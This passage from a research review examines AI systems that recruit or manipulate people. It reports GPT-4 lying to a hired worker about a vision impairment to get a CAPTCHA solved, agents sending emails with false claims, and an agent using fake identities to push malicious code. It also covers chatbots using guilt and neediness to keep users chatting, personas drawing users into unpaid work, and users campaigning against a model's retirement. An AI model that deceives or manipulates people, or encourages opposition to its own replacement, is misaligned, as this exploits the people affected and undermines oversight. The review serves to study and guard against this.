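| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63.3 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Demands an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43.1 | 0.98 | 47.9 |
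| Says it needs the user | 41.7 | 0.93 | 70.0 |

All five replies kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one. The paper's summary reports increases of up to 14 times, but that figure is for messages, and it looks large because people who got a polite goodbye sent hardly any. The needy reply kept people 26 seconds longer and the hint kept them 82 seconds longer. Over 1,000 goodbyes, that would come to about 7 hours and 23 hours.

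The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of emotion, because "Goodbye and take care" ends a conversation, while all the other replies leave something unanswered. A friendly question about the user's evening plans might have kept people just as long, but the experiment did not include one. The most effective reply, the hint, did not appeal to guilt or pity.

De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In about three quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving. About 43% of the replies were polite, rising to 54% after the needy message. Before leaving, one person assured Jessie that it had been "more than enough". Being polite took people a little time, unlike giving kind ratings in the politeness experiments, and they knew that Jessie was a chatbot. Their average age was 42, close to the age group in which the CASA effect seems to be strongest.

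Other people were annoyed. Negative reactions made up 33% of replies after the chatbot pretended to grab the user and 21% after the needy message, compared with 4% after the hint. One participant wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol." On Reddit, participants called the chatbot clingy and compared it with possessive former partners.

Anger helped to explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words, but not why they stayed longer. This is consistent with people typing an irritated answer and then leaving. Guilt explained none of the increase, although several replies seemed designed to make people feel guilty. The researchers had expected this, because people feel guilty mainly towards those they are close to, and the participants had known Jessie for only a quarter of an hour. People who have talked to the same companion every night for a year might feel more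 guilt.

The researchers also ran an experiment with 1,160 people, in which the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. This is the only direct test of duration in these studies. Because the hint depends on curiosity, the result provides little evidence about whether neediness becomes more effective as a relationship grows.

Neediness seems to serve a company poorly, since it gained the least time and made people far more likely to say they would quit. The hint gained the most time and did not raise their intention to quit. People rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply but did not seem to hold this against the app. If companies drop the tactics that make users angry, those that remain will be the ones people mind least, and these may also take the most time from them.

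### Unpaid work for a chatbot's persona

Lopez (2025) reports in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a long post on the forum LessWrong, that some people have spent weeks or months acting on behalf of a chatbot. Lopez read hundreds of user accounts, mostly on Reddit, whose owners said they had "awakened" a persona, a character that a language model plays, with its own name and manner. Most cases began with GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and they became common in April 2025.

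The users posted long manifestos that the persona had written, and founded discussion groups and websites for it. They spread short prompts, known as seeds, that bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. They also saved descriptions of a persona, known as spores, so it could continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. Some campaigned for the rights of AI systems, and some carried messages between two personas by copying and pasting. On many of their accounts, these activities replaced nearly everything the user had posted about before.

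Lopez looked for people who fitted the pattern, so the post cannot show how common they are among ChatGPT users. It lists heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but it has no control group of comparable users who did not "awaken" a persona, so nobody can tell whether these factors predict anything. Lopez dates the start of the wave to a GPT-4o update in late March 2025 because the timing fits, which is reasonable but still a guess.

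It is also unclear whether the users or the personas began the work. Lopez writes that the personas convince users to do things for them, and that most of these users did not seem like people who would start such projects. But public posts mainly show the results. Many users began by pasting in a seed they found online, which means they had gone looking for a persona of this kind. Lopez acknowledges that users often want to bring out this behaviour and show it to others.

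One reader of the post proposed a simpler explanation, that the users believe what the personas tell them. Someone who thinks that a conscious being is trapped in a chatbot and will vanish when the conversation ends has an obvious reason to help. The reader called this "misguided altruism" and doubted that parasitism was the right comparison. The reader argued that describing Christianity as a text that spreads by infecting people would leave out that Christians think it is true.

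Lopez replied that users act largely out of altruism and curiosity, but also out of an inflated sense of their own importance, which the chatbot has encouraged. Lopez argued that a relationship can be parasitic even if the user means well, since a parasite's host may feel happy. According to Lopez, most of these personas are parasitic because they reinforce false beliefs. Other cases looked harmless, and in some the persona seemed to have helped the user.

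The disagreement is partly about words, because both sides accept that the users meant well. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, points out that talk of parasites has so far mostly described the phenomenon, and asks what it would predict. The two explanations do differ on one point, because if people work for a persona because they believe it is conscious, they should stop when they no longer believe that. Lopez reports that users usually recovered after catching the chatbot in a blatant lie, which fits this prediction, though they may just have lost trust in it.

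If the users were acting on belief, the persona's story about itself persuaded them to help, much as a backstory does for a robot. The important claim was about what the persona is, which users cannot check. A controlled test could vary whether the same persona claims to be conscious and whether it asks for help, then count what people do for it. These accounts include no such test, and it would be hard to run ethically with people who are vulnerable to delusions.

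### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 and removed most users' access to the old model. Thousands of people protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying users. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), one researcher saw users' attachment to GPT-4o as a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Lopez wonders whether the model's return was only luck, and warns that future models will know that such a campaign can work.

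*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts by the protesters on X, written by only 381 accounts over nine days in August. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some posts did both, but most did neither. As Lai notes, posts under a campaign's hashtag are a performance for an audience, so users may have exaggerated their grief.

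Some posts read like expressions of gratitude. One user wrote that GPT-4o "saved me from anxiety and depression", and people who feel that a machine has helped them for months may want to do something for it in return. But the users also wanted GPT-4o back for themselves. People who petition to keep a local library open are also both grateful to it and keen to keep borrowing books, and nobody concludes from this that the library has manipulated them.

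Many protesters objected to the way OpenAI had made the change. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to mention users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not detectably more likely to express grief or betrayal. Of the posts with words such as "forced", 52% mentioned rights, though there were only 31 such posts. Lai treats this as an association, which is all that such data can show. The pattern fits customers defending their own interests better than people carrying out a chatbot's wishes.

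A later and much larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), points the same way. It classified 6,262 posts from the movement as collective action, or 10.9% of the roughly 57,400 posts that could be classified. The largest group, at 30%, described people's experiences with GPT-4o and their opinions of how OpenAI had behaved. Neither study had a comparison group, such as users of a less friendly model that a company withdrew just as suddenly. If those users had protested as loudly, the campaign could be explained without GPT-4o's warmth.

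## AI agents that recruit strangers

In the donation and scam experiments, researchers recruited the participants and the AI only had to talk to them. An AI agent with an email account and a means of payment can look for people itself when it needs help. Software cannot collect a package from a post office or hold up a sign in the street. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges require new customers to prove their identity with documents that an agent doesn't have. Many websites won't open an account until the applicant solves a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. Other steps need permission from a particular person, such as the programmer who decides which changes go into shared software.

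An AI agent can get a stranger's help by paying them, asking for a favour or deceiving them. If it pays, it may not need any social engineering. If it asks for a favour, it relies on the person's goodwill, curiosity or sense of duty. If it deceives them, it gives a false reason for the request or hides that it is an AI. A single request can combine all three.

It also matters who set the goal and how much a human steered the agent. An agent that hires somebody because it was told to shows that it can hire people, but not that it would have come up with the idea itself.

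### The worker who helped GPT-4

The best-known case comes from a test of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI included an excerpt from the test transcript in its safety report on the model. The evaluators, ARC Evals (now METR), later published most of the transcript in *The TaskRabbit example*.

The researchers came up with the idea of hiring somebody. They gave GPT-4 the overall objective of autonomous replication and adaptation, which *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes as acquiring resources, making copies of itself and adapting to new challenges. They then told it to hire a human to open an account at 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee, and to get the login details. They gave it an account on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, along with the false name Mary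 Brown and a debit card with a $250 balance. A researcher carried out GPT-4's typed commands in a browser and described the results in text.

GPT-4 wrote an advertisement offering $20 for less than an hour's work and chose a worker, who soon opened the account. When GPT-4 tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and planned to pass the puzzle to a copy of itself. A researcher replaced that plan with the thought that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then apologised to the worker for bothering him again and asked for help. He solved the puzzle from a screenshot.

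When the website showed a second puzzle, the worker asked for the first time, with a laughing emoji, whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one and make up an excuse instead. It replied that it had a vision impairment, and he sent the solution within five minutes of his question. GPT-4 gave him a five-star review and a 10% tip, but the CAPTCHA had expired by the time it returned to the login page. The researcher didn't want to press the worker further and ended the test.

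It is unclear how much GPT-4's excuse, a one-sentence backstory, achieved. The worker had already opened the account and solved one puzzle without it. TaskRabbit had recorded the job as finished before GPT-4 sent him any screenshots, so he was probably no longer working for the $20. However, he had just asked for a review, which gave him a reason to keep his customer happy. He might also have helped if GPT-4 had admitted to being software, since his question about that was half in jest. The researchers did not test an honest answer on another worker.

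Some retellings overstate GPT-4's initiative. According to The Preamble, the researchers challenged it to solve a CAPTCHA, which makes hiring a person sound like its own idea. The description Cox quoted in Vice ends with the worker providing the results, so readers would not learn that GPT-4 never gained access. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* rightly emphasizes the debit card and the narrow task.

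Futurism's *No, I'm not a robot* wrongly reports that the prompt told GPT-4 to hide that it was a robot and to invent an excuse. In the transcript, GPT-4 wrote both ideas itself. The researchers had already started the deception by supplying the false name. On the published evidence, GPT-4 came up with the lie about its eyesight on its own, but the researchers withheld the exact wording of their standard prompt, which might have contained a hint.

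ARC Evals allowed hints because it wanted to explore abilities the model did not quite have. In later research by Kinniment and colleagues, humans no longer helped stuck agents and stepped in only when a model refused a task.

### RentAHuman

In February 2026, the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website that made it easier for AI agents to hire and pay people. An agent can search profiles or post a task through a software interface. The site holds the payment until the requester approves proof of the work.

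According to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, an AI called Symbient offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid them to hold it. Another listing offered $5 for photos of things an AI would find "fascinating or confusing", and a third asked someone to collect a registered package. The Decoder thought the platform was probably a gimmick. Semafor, citing WIRED, mentions jobs counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton for $100 an hour.

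RentAHuman's own figures mostly count sign-ups. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported that the site claimed more than 81,000 workers and around 80 active agents soon after its launch. The article also mentions reports that few users had connected the cryptocurrency wallet they needed to receive payment. The site has since claimed more than 787,000 profiles, but its home page doesn't give the number of completed tasks.

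Independent figures are much smaller. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every public listing on 20 February and found 303. The home page at the time showed 12,049 "bounties", the site's word for paid tasks. That number exactly matches the total openings for workers across the 303 listings. A single listing can have openings for hundreds of people to follow a social media account. Semafor's figure of more than 11,000 job ads may come from the same counter.

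The median price was $25 per worker. There was no shortage of willing workers, with a median of 29 applications per listing, but requesters had filled only 2.4% of the places by one of the paper's counts and 0.8% by another. Of the 37 listings marked "completed", 35 had not filled a single place, so a requester had apparently hired somebody and got the work done in only two.

Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some requesters get the work during the application stage and then close the listing without paying. One of the two applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as it required, sent a screenshot, and heard nothing. Requesters can therefore get work this way, but one attempt isn't enough to tell how common it is. Many of the 35 requesters may have given up or been testing the site. A reporter also earned nothing in two days, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*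 (2026).

For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026), YeckehZaare collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Of these, 779 advertised a task for a worker, and 48.5% of those tasks required physical action. Requesters asked for a photo as proof in 37.1% of the 779 and for something that identified the worker in 30.9%. They had already cancelled 404 of the 779. The data do not show whether anyone did the work or was paid.

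### Who is doing the hiring

It is also hard to tell how many of the requesters are AI agents. In February, just 28 accounts had posted 99 of the 303 listings through the interfaces meant for software. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. Another told workers to send their results to an address that only works on the poster's own computer, which makes sense for a program but not for a person.

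These are good signs of automation, but a person can write a script that posts a listing every half minute. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that a human could be running any of the accounts. They add that an agent controlling an ordinary browser would look like a person in their data, so there could be more automation than they found.

In February, the site labeled the requester as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through the software interfaces. Workers on a site that advertises jobs from AI agents therefore had no reliable way to know whether an agent had hired them. By the end of May, 72 of YeckehZaare's 779 listings had a label that named an agent or bot. Those listings came from only 20 display names, and either the users or the platform had chosen the labels.

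Listings with an agent or bot label asked for physical action more often than those with a human label (75.0% compared with 44.7%), as one would expect if software hires people for what it can't do. But 30 of the 72 were for research fieldwork, so a few requesters with similar projects could have produced the difference. *Rent a human*, from heise online, reports that people write some of the requests, and that some are nonsense that probably serves to feed the excitement about AI agents.

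The clearest sign of an agent taking initiative comes from a convention that one was helping to run. According to Semafor, the agent noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. People had presumably told it to keep the event supplied, but it seems to have decided to hire someone itself. Other agents may have made similar decisions on RentAHuman, but a listing doesn't show what instructions the agent was given.

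A requester can pay workers and still deceive them about the purpose of the work. Some listings paid people to phone a public library and report its opening hours, and others paid $3 to $5 in cryptocurrency for registering with an exchange and passing its identity check. The workers saw what they had to do but not why the requester wanted it done. They also might not know whom to hold responsible. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that an AI agent has no legal identity, so the other party to the contract might be its developer, the company that owns the account, or the platform.

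### Emails from agents

Agents that have no money to offer can still write to people. In AI Village, a project that the American non-profit Sage started in April 2025, several AI agents each have a computer and internet access and share a group chat. Sage sets them open-ended goals. According to Willison, the first was to raise as much money for charity as they could.

The project's own account, AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, reports that agents running on four versions of Anthropic's Claude tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most contained errors, inventions or possibly lies, though AI Digest avoids the word "lies" because nobody knows what the models intended. A charity that acts on a false claim is misled whatever the intent, but intent matters for judging the agents. A model may invent a success story because it confuses a plan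 with a result, which calls for better checks on its facts, or because it expects the story to persuade people, which is a different fault.

In one AI Village email, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 thanked the programmer Rob Pike for his contributions to computing and asked for nothing. Pike was furious. In his reply, quoted by Gizmodo, he attacked the companies behind such systems for their waste and for having "vile machines" thank him. Gratitude from a stranger usually makes people a little more willing to help, but here it had the opposite effect, though Pike is only one person and had strong views about AI companies.

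The mathematician Hannah Fry tried out an AI agent in a video from May 2026 (Status-Q, *Hannah Fry tries an AI agent*, 2026). Her team built the agent with OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, and let it name itself. It chose Cass, short for Cassandra. According to *A Postscript about Claude Mythos*, which summarises the video, Cass complained to the local council about potholes and contacted a member of parliament within seconds. It also spent more than $100 on language model fees trying to buy paperclips, but failed.

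When the team asked Cass to start a business, it designed novelty mugs, opened an online shop and emailed a Guardian journalist to promote them. Emailing a journalist was apparently the agent's own idea. This appeal needed more persuasion than a pothole report, which a council has to deal with whoever sends it, because the journalist could simply delete the email. Claw Times reports that Cass also leaked every credential it had onto a public website.

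Some agents say openly that they are AI. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026), the computer security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces a message from a sender that described itself as an autonomous Claude agent. The sender said it had a wallet containing $4.75 and 24 hours to turn this into $10, and that its rules forbade it to use its operator's identity, forge documents or claim to be human. Schneier calls the two emails he received "vaguely coherent".

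The agent's account of its small wallet and deadline is a backstory, like those the robots told. It may be true, but Schneier had no easy way to check it. A person could have written the email or told the agent exactly what to say.

Other messages of this kind offer something in return. The maker of the database program DB Pro received sales pitches from two self-declared AI agents after he commented on a programmers' forum. One quoted his own words and asked whether his discount was working. He admitted that he could not fault the other's targeting. Tom's Guide, citing the New York Times, reports that an agent using the name Isabella Cognita wrote to Cameron Berg, who had published a paper on whether language models report subjective experience. Such agents have offered to help researchers with their work on AI consciousness. A researcher who accepts may spend hours answering the agent.

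### Capability, inclination and success rates

The cases differ most in how much the agent decided for itself:

| Case | Route | Who set the goal | What the agent seems to have chosen | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the hired worker | Pay, with deceit | Researchers, who told it to hire someone | The worker and the excuse | Worker helped, login failed |
| RentAHuman | Mostly pay | Usually unknown | Usually unknown | In February, two of 303 listings both completed and filled |
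| AI Village | Appeal, often with false claims | Sage | What the emails claimed | About 300 attempted emails |
| Cass | Appeal | Fry's team | Promoting the mugs to a journalist | Email sent |
| Email to Schneier | Appeal, openly as an AI | An operator, by the email's account | Unknown | Schneier published it |

These cases are good evidence that AI agents can recruit strangers. In 2023, GPT-4 could already write a job advertisement, agree on terms and keep a worker cooperative, and the agents of 2026 run on much stronger models. The difficulties were mostly practical. GPT-4 got its answer but lost it when a timer ran out, Cass could not complete a purchase, and requesters on RentAHuman had plenty of applicants but hired few of them. Finding willing people seems to have been easier than making use of them, at least when money was offered.

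There is less evidence about inclination, meaning what an agent does when nobody has told it to involve people. GPT-4 was told to hire someone, so the test is little evidence of whether it would have sought human help unprompted, though it did tell one lie unprompted. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an agent that used fake identities, without being told to deceive, to pressure a software maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI warns that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is outside its tests.

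Measuring how inclined agents are to recruit people would take an experiment in which human help is useful but optional. Researchers could give many agents the same task, count how many contact a person, and record whether they pay, ask or lie. The people contacted would have to be volunteers. An agent that recognised the test might also behave better than usual.

These cases don't give a success rate, because none includes both the number of people an agent asked in a known group and the number who complied. In the GPT-4 test, the agent asked one worker, and he helped. Taken as a sample, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. The worker was also paid and had chosen to take odd jobs, and a researcher had suggested going back to him.

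The 300 emails from AI Village would be a much better basis for estimating how often people do what an agent asks. If 15 recipients had done what an email asked, for instance, the rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%. But 300 is the number of emails the agents tried to send, and some may not have arrived. The rate could also be quite different for accurate messages or other recipients, because these messages were mostly inaccurate and went to charities and games journalists.

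RentAHuman's workers come to the site looking for jobs. Their applications show that people will work for a requester that may be an AI, but most people have never visited the site, so the applications don't show how willing people in general would be. Dividing hires by openings doesn't measure willingness either, because it gives how often requesters chose somebody.

The emails that became public are not a representative sample. Schneier, Pike and the maker of DB Pro, who all have an audience, wrote about the messages they received. People who delete such an email are unlikely to report it, and those who send an agent $5 may be too embarrassed to mention it or may never learn that a machine wrote to them.

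## Fair requests, manipulation and protection

When an AI agent emails a stranger to ask for five dollars, it matters more whether the recipient knows what they are agreeing to and can easily say no than whether a machine sent the email. Charities send similar emails, and people can delete them, so the request isn't wrong just because it came from an AI.

### The case for asking

Some machines cannot work without help. A delivery robot that cannot press the button at a crossing has to ask a passer-by or wait for a member of staff, and helping takes the passer-by only a few seconds. Okada, a robot designer, proposed "weak robots", which have deliberate imperfections because helping them is supposed to be good for people. One of these, the Sociable Trash Box, needs people to collect rubbish for it. People have seemed happy to help such robots, but Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in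 *The Benefits of Prosociality towards AI Agents* that nobody had shown that helping made them happy.

Zhu and colleagues tested the idea with a chatbot. They paid people $3 to try a chat program and fill in a questionnaire. An AI agent called Chati then told most of them that it was developing a messaging app and asked them five questions, such as what they liked about the app they used most. A control group of 36 people skipped this part. Everyone rated their mood, self-esteem and loneliness before and after, on scales from 1 to 7.

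Loneliness fell by 0.47 points among the 259 people who helped and by 0.16 in the control group (95% confidence interval for the difference: about 0.08 to 0.54). Helping had no detectable overall effect on mood or self-esteem. The results depended on how Chati asked. It told about half the helpers that they could skip the questions and gave the others no choice. It also told about half the helpers how their answers would improve the app and simply thanked the rest.

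| Group | Change in loneliness | Change in positive mood |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | −0.16 | −0.33 |
| Free to refuse | −0.62 | +0.18 |
| Had to help | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Heard how their answers would be useful | −0.63 | +0.17 |
| Received only thanks | −0.32 | −0.18 |

People who had to help, or who received only thanks, did not do detectably better than the control group. If helping a machine benefits people, it seems to do so mainly when they choose to help and can see what they achieved.

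However, the comparison between free and forced helpers is biased because Zhu and colleagues dropped 93 people who declined to help. If all 93 came from the groups that could refuse, about four in ten people in those groups said no, leaving only willing helpers in the analysis. The other groups still included people who would have preferred not to help.

The control group also had no conversation with Chati. Chati asked the helpers about their habits and responded to each answer, so they may have felt less lonely because someone seemed interested in them. A better control group would have chatted with Chati for just as long without helping it.

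Some helpers first talked to Chati about music and films for five minutes, and it often claimed to share their tastes ("Huge fan here too!"). These helpers felt more connected to Chati than the other helpers did (4.94 against 3.60 out of 7), but helping did not improve their mood detectably more. The chat may already have cheered them up before they first rated their mood.

The researchers made up the story that Chati was developing an app and needed help, including its promises to use people's suggestions. People who were told how useful they had been felt better, but what they were told was untrue. A benefit to the helper therefore isn't enough to make a request fair, since people can also enjoy helping a swindler.

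### Children and a robot that asks for help

When a machine asks people for help, they can also come to trust it more. In *Can You Help Me?* (Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 100 children aged 6 to 10 played a tablet game with a small robot called Misty, in which each player searched for gold under a set of squares. Four times during the game, Misty said that its camera had disconnected or that it didn't know which square to pick. It then asked half the children for help and told the others that it would guess or choose for itself. With half the children in each group, it also said it was scared or stressed, and changed its eyes and voice to match.

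On a scale from 0 to 3, children trusted the robot Misty more when it asked for help (2.72 against 2.43). Whether it expressed emotion made no detectable difference to trust. But children felt closer to a robot that expressed emotion and asked for help than to one that only expressed emotion (2.56 against 2.06). Flanagan and colleagues suggest that admitting a weakness makes a robot seem more trustworthy, as it does with people. Children may also have trusted the robot more because it listened to them, since its requests for help gave them a say in its moves.

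The extra trust did not detectably lead to more help. At the end, Misty asked every child to fetch its charging pad from another table. Older children were more likely to fetch it, but whether Misty had asked for help during the game made no detectable difference.

Misty's problems were also scripted, so the robot was asking for help it didn't need. Children gave it higher trust scores, and one of the trust questions was about honesty. Gaining trust this way could be useful in a classroom, but a dishonest machine could start with a small, harmless request and then make a worse one.

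### Work done for a false reason

A machine that feigns need gets people to help for a false reason. Someone who answers Chati's questions has agreed to help improve an app that doesn't exist. They lose a few minutes that they might have given to somebody with a real problem. If they find out, they may be less willing to help the next robot that is actually stuck.

People often leave details out of requests, as when a friend asks for help moving house without mentioning the piano. A reasonable test of fairness is whether the person would still have agreed if they had known the truth about the need, the requester and who benefits. But someone can know all this and still give in to pressure, for example by paying to stop a virtual pet from whimpering, so a fair request must also be easy to refuse.

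A delivery robot stuck in the snow passes this test if it asks for a push, because its need is real and visible and people can walk on. The case is less simple for a fleet. If a company runs 1,000 robots and each needs three 30-second pushes a day, passers-by do 25 hours of work a day that the company might otherwise pay staff to do. No single helper has much to complain about, but a city could reasonably ask the company for something in return. If the robot also shows a sad face, it displays a feeling it doesn't have, even though its need is real. This matters little unless the face is why people help.

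A robot that talks about an invented childhood is harder to judge, because hardly anyone believes that a robot had one. But a story can affect people who don't believe it. Darling and colleagues' participants hesitated longer before hitting a toy introduced as Frank, who liked the colour red, although few can have believed that he did. An invented childhood is unfair in a request for labour because it has nothing to do with whether the work is worth doing. If the robot needs labelled pictures to find doors, it can say so. A true story about a damaged wheel is different, because it tells people what is wrong and how they can help.

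A chatbot can do someone a favour to get one in return without saying anything false. It could find a traveller a cheap flight and later ask for a good review. Shops give away free samples for a similar reason, and few people call that fraud. But the traveller couldn't consider the request before accepting the favour, because the chatbot hadn't mentioned it. If it had, the favour would have been a trade. In Christchurch, the robot that lost on purpose and announced that it would need help later got the least help, which is weak evidence that openness removes the advantage. If a favour works only while its purpose is hidden, the person probably wouldn't have agreed if they had known that purpose.

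### Saying who is asking and who benefits

The simplest protection is for a machine to say that it is an AI. This would have removed the main deception in the romance scam experiment, where volunteers thought they had made a human friend. People also become less generous in games with money once they know their partner is a machine. But disclosure does little to prevent pity. Li and colleagues told participants that the chatbot Jamie was an AI, and many still felt empathy for it. People also can't tell from disclosure whether the machine's need is real.

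Naming who benefits gives people a better reason to say yes or no. It may also make them more generous, as it did in the Max Planck experiments on sharing money, so a fraudster has good reason to falsely name a children's hospital as the beneficiary. To protect people, the statement would have to include something they can check, such as a charity's registration number. Honest companies might dislike the rule because "your push saves us a call-out" is a weak appeal. Researchers do not seem to have tested how people respond to a statement like that.

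### Limiting displays of emotion

Wieringa, who studied robots that make sounds of pain, wants governments to decide when chatbots and robots may express emotions. According to Radboud University, she doesn't support a complete ban, because emotional robots could be useful in therapy. Most of her participants agreed that robots should respond realistically to mistreatment, to show that violence is not acceptable.

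The experiment with Misty suggests that such limits would do little harm to honest requests. Every child the neutral robot asked for help gave it advice about the game at least once, compared with 92% of those the frightened robot asked. Children wanted to play again more with the frightened robot (2.60 out of 3, against 2.04 for the neutral one), which might appeal to teachers but also to companies that charge for playing time.

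Limits on emotion would also miss some effective methods. When users said goodbye to the chatbot Jessie, a hint that it had more to say kept them chatting longer than neediness did. Regulators would have to decide what counts as emotion, since "Sorry, I'm stuck!" could be either a polite phrase or a display of embarrassment.

### Warning people

General advance warnings have often failed. At Harvard, most students who met the cookie robot alone let it in despite the recent email about thieves. *Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020), a review, concludes that no single measure solves the problem. It adds that suspicion protects people only if the risk of complying outweighs the benefit.

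A warning during the attempt could work better, because the person can apply it to the request in front of them. An experiment in Waterloo, Canada, gives some evidence, though it was still running when its first results appeared in 2023. Furhat, a robot head, narrated a text adventure to 27 people, eight in the same room and 19 over a video call. Some choices in the story copied social engineers' tricks. For example, players came to a town where everyone walked backwards, and the players had to decide whether to do the same. After each of these choices, Furhat advised the player to do the opposite, and the player chose again.

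At first, players on the video call went along with 32% of the tricks. After the robot's advice, they reversed about 65% of those decisions, but also 47% of their refusals. On those averages, they ended up going along with about 44% of the tricks, more than before the advice.

Players seem to have followed the robot whether its advice was good or bad. No players chose twice without advice, so some may have changed their minds just because they were asked again. The experiment suggests that a robot can talk people out of a bad decision, but also shows why an attacker would want to control the robot.

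Even software that honestly warned people about manipulative requests would raise many false alarms. If it flagged 90% of manipulative requests and 5% of honest ones, and one request in 100 were manipulative, only about 15% of its warnings would be correct, and people might soon ignore them.

### Asking a second person

Companies often require a second person to approve a large payment or a change to important software. This requirement can also stop an AI agent, as it did when the software maintainer in AISI's incident refused to approve malicious code.

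*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) shows how a second opinion can fail. It tested AI agents as victims of fraud, so people might behave differently. In some scenarios, the agent contacted family members to check the attacker's story, but an accomplice confirmed it and the agent went ahead with more confidence. In another pattern, the attacker first asked for a registration fee of 50 yuan and later for more than 3,000. The agent judged each request separately and did not notice the growing risk.

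An approval system for people could have the same weaknesses. The person who approves a payment should be someone the requester didn't choose, and should see the total paid so far as well as the latest amount. They should probably decide alone, since groups at Harvard let the plain robot in more readily than individuals did. An approver who knows that a colleague has already checked a request may look at it less carefully.

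### Testing models before release

Developers could look for manipulation before release by having simulated users talk to a model thousands of times. De Freitas and colleagues ran a similar test by saying goodbye to companion apps. They found no manipulative replies in 200 attempts on Flourish, but the true rate could still be as high as 1.8%. At that rate, an app with a million goodbyes a day would send 18,000 manipulative replies. If 3,000 tests found none, the upper limit would fall to about 0.12%.

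Finding out whether such replies persuade people takes an experiment with volunteers, because counting the replies does not show their effect. Short tests would also miss a chatbot that starts asking for favours only after a month of friendly conversation. Developers could give a model a long invented history with a user and then test how it asks for favours, though a simulated user may not react as a lonely person would.

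### The law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. According to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban applies only if the system also materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, and causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

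According to the German guidance, the bans are meant to stop AI systems from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". A machine that tricks people into unpaid work seems to treat them this way. However, the harm condition would exclude most such appeals, because spending ten minutes answering Chati's questions is not a significant harm. The ban could apply if a machine tricked someone into giving away their savings, which would be a significant harm, or into opening a door to a burglar. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, also mention harm that accumulates over time. This might cover a companion app that persuaded a lonely user to spend hours promoting it every day.

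Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes protecting autonomous decisions as the underlying goal of this ban and of a second one, on exploiting certain vulnerabilities. The second ban covers vulnerabilities due to age, so it could matter for children who trust a robot more when it asks for help. It also requires significant harm. According to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados, the EU has added two more bans that apply from 2 December 2026, but these cover intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, so they do not affect appeals for help.

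The duty to disclose AI is newer. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) explains that from 2 August 2026 providers have to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with one. Providers of systems on the market before August have until 2 December to start marking the content those systems generate, but they get no extension for disclosing interactions. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* lists chatbots, AI agents and avatars as examples of systems people interact with directly. Providers outside the EU have the same duty if people in the EU use the system's output.

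The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI doesn't apply where this is obvious to a reasonably observant person, so a talking delivery robot may not have to announce what it is. *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, defines an interactive system as an AI system that its provider intends to interact with people and that communicates with them directly. A robot vacuum cleaner that a thief drives by phone would probably fall outside these rules because a person controls it. It is less clear whether an agent that posts a job on RentAHuman communicates directly with the workers who read the listing.

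Under this rule, a chatbot that asks for unpaid help or an agent that emails strangers would normally have to disclose that it is an AI. It would not have to prove that it needs the help or say who profits from it.

### California and China

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake such a chatbot for a human, the operator must state clearly that it is artificial. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must disclose this even without that risk and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours.

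The California law would therefore apply to a companion that asked for unpaid help while passing for a person. It doesn't stop an openly artificial companion from asking, even if the companion invents a reason. An agent that sends one email to a stranger would not count as a companion, because it has no ongoing relationship with the recipient.

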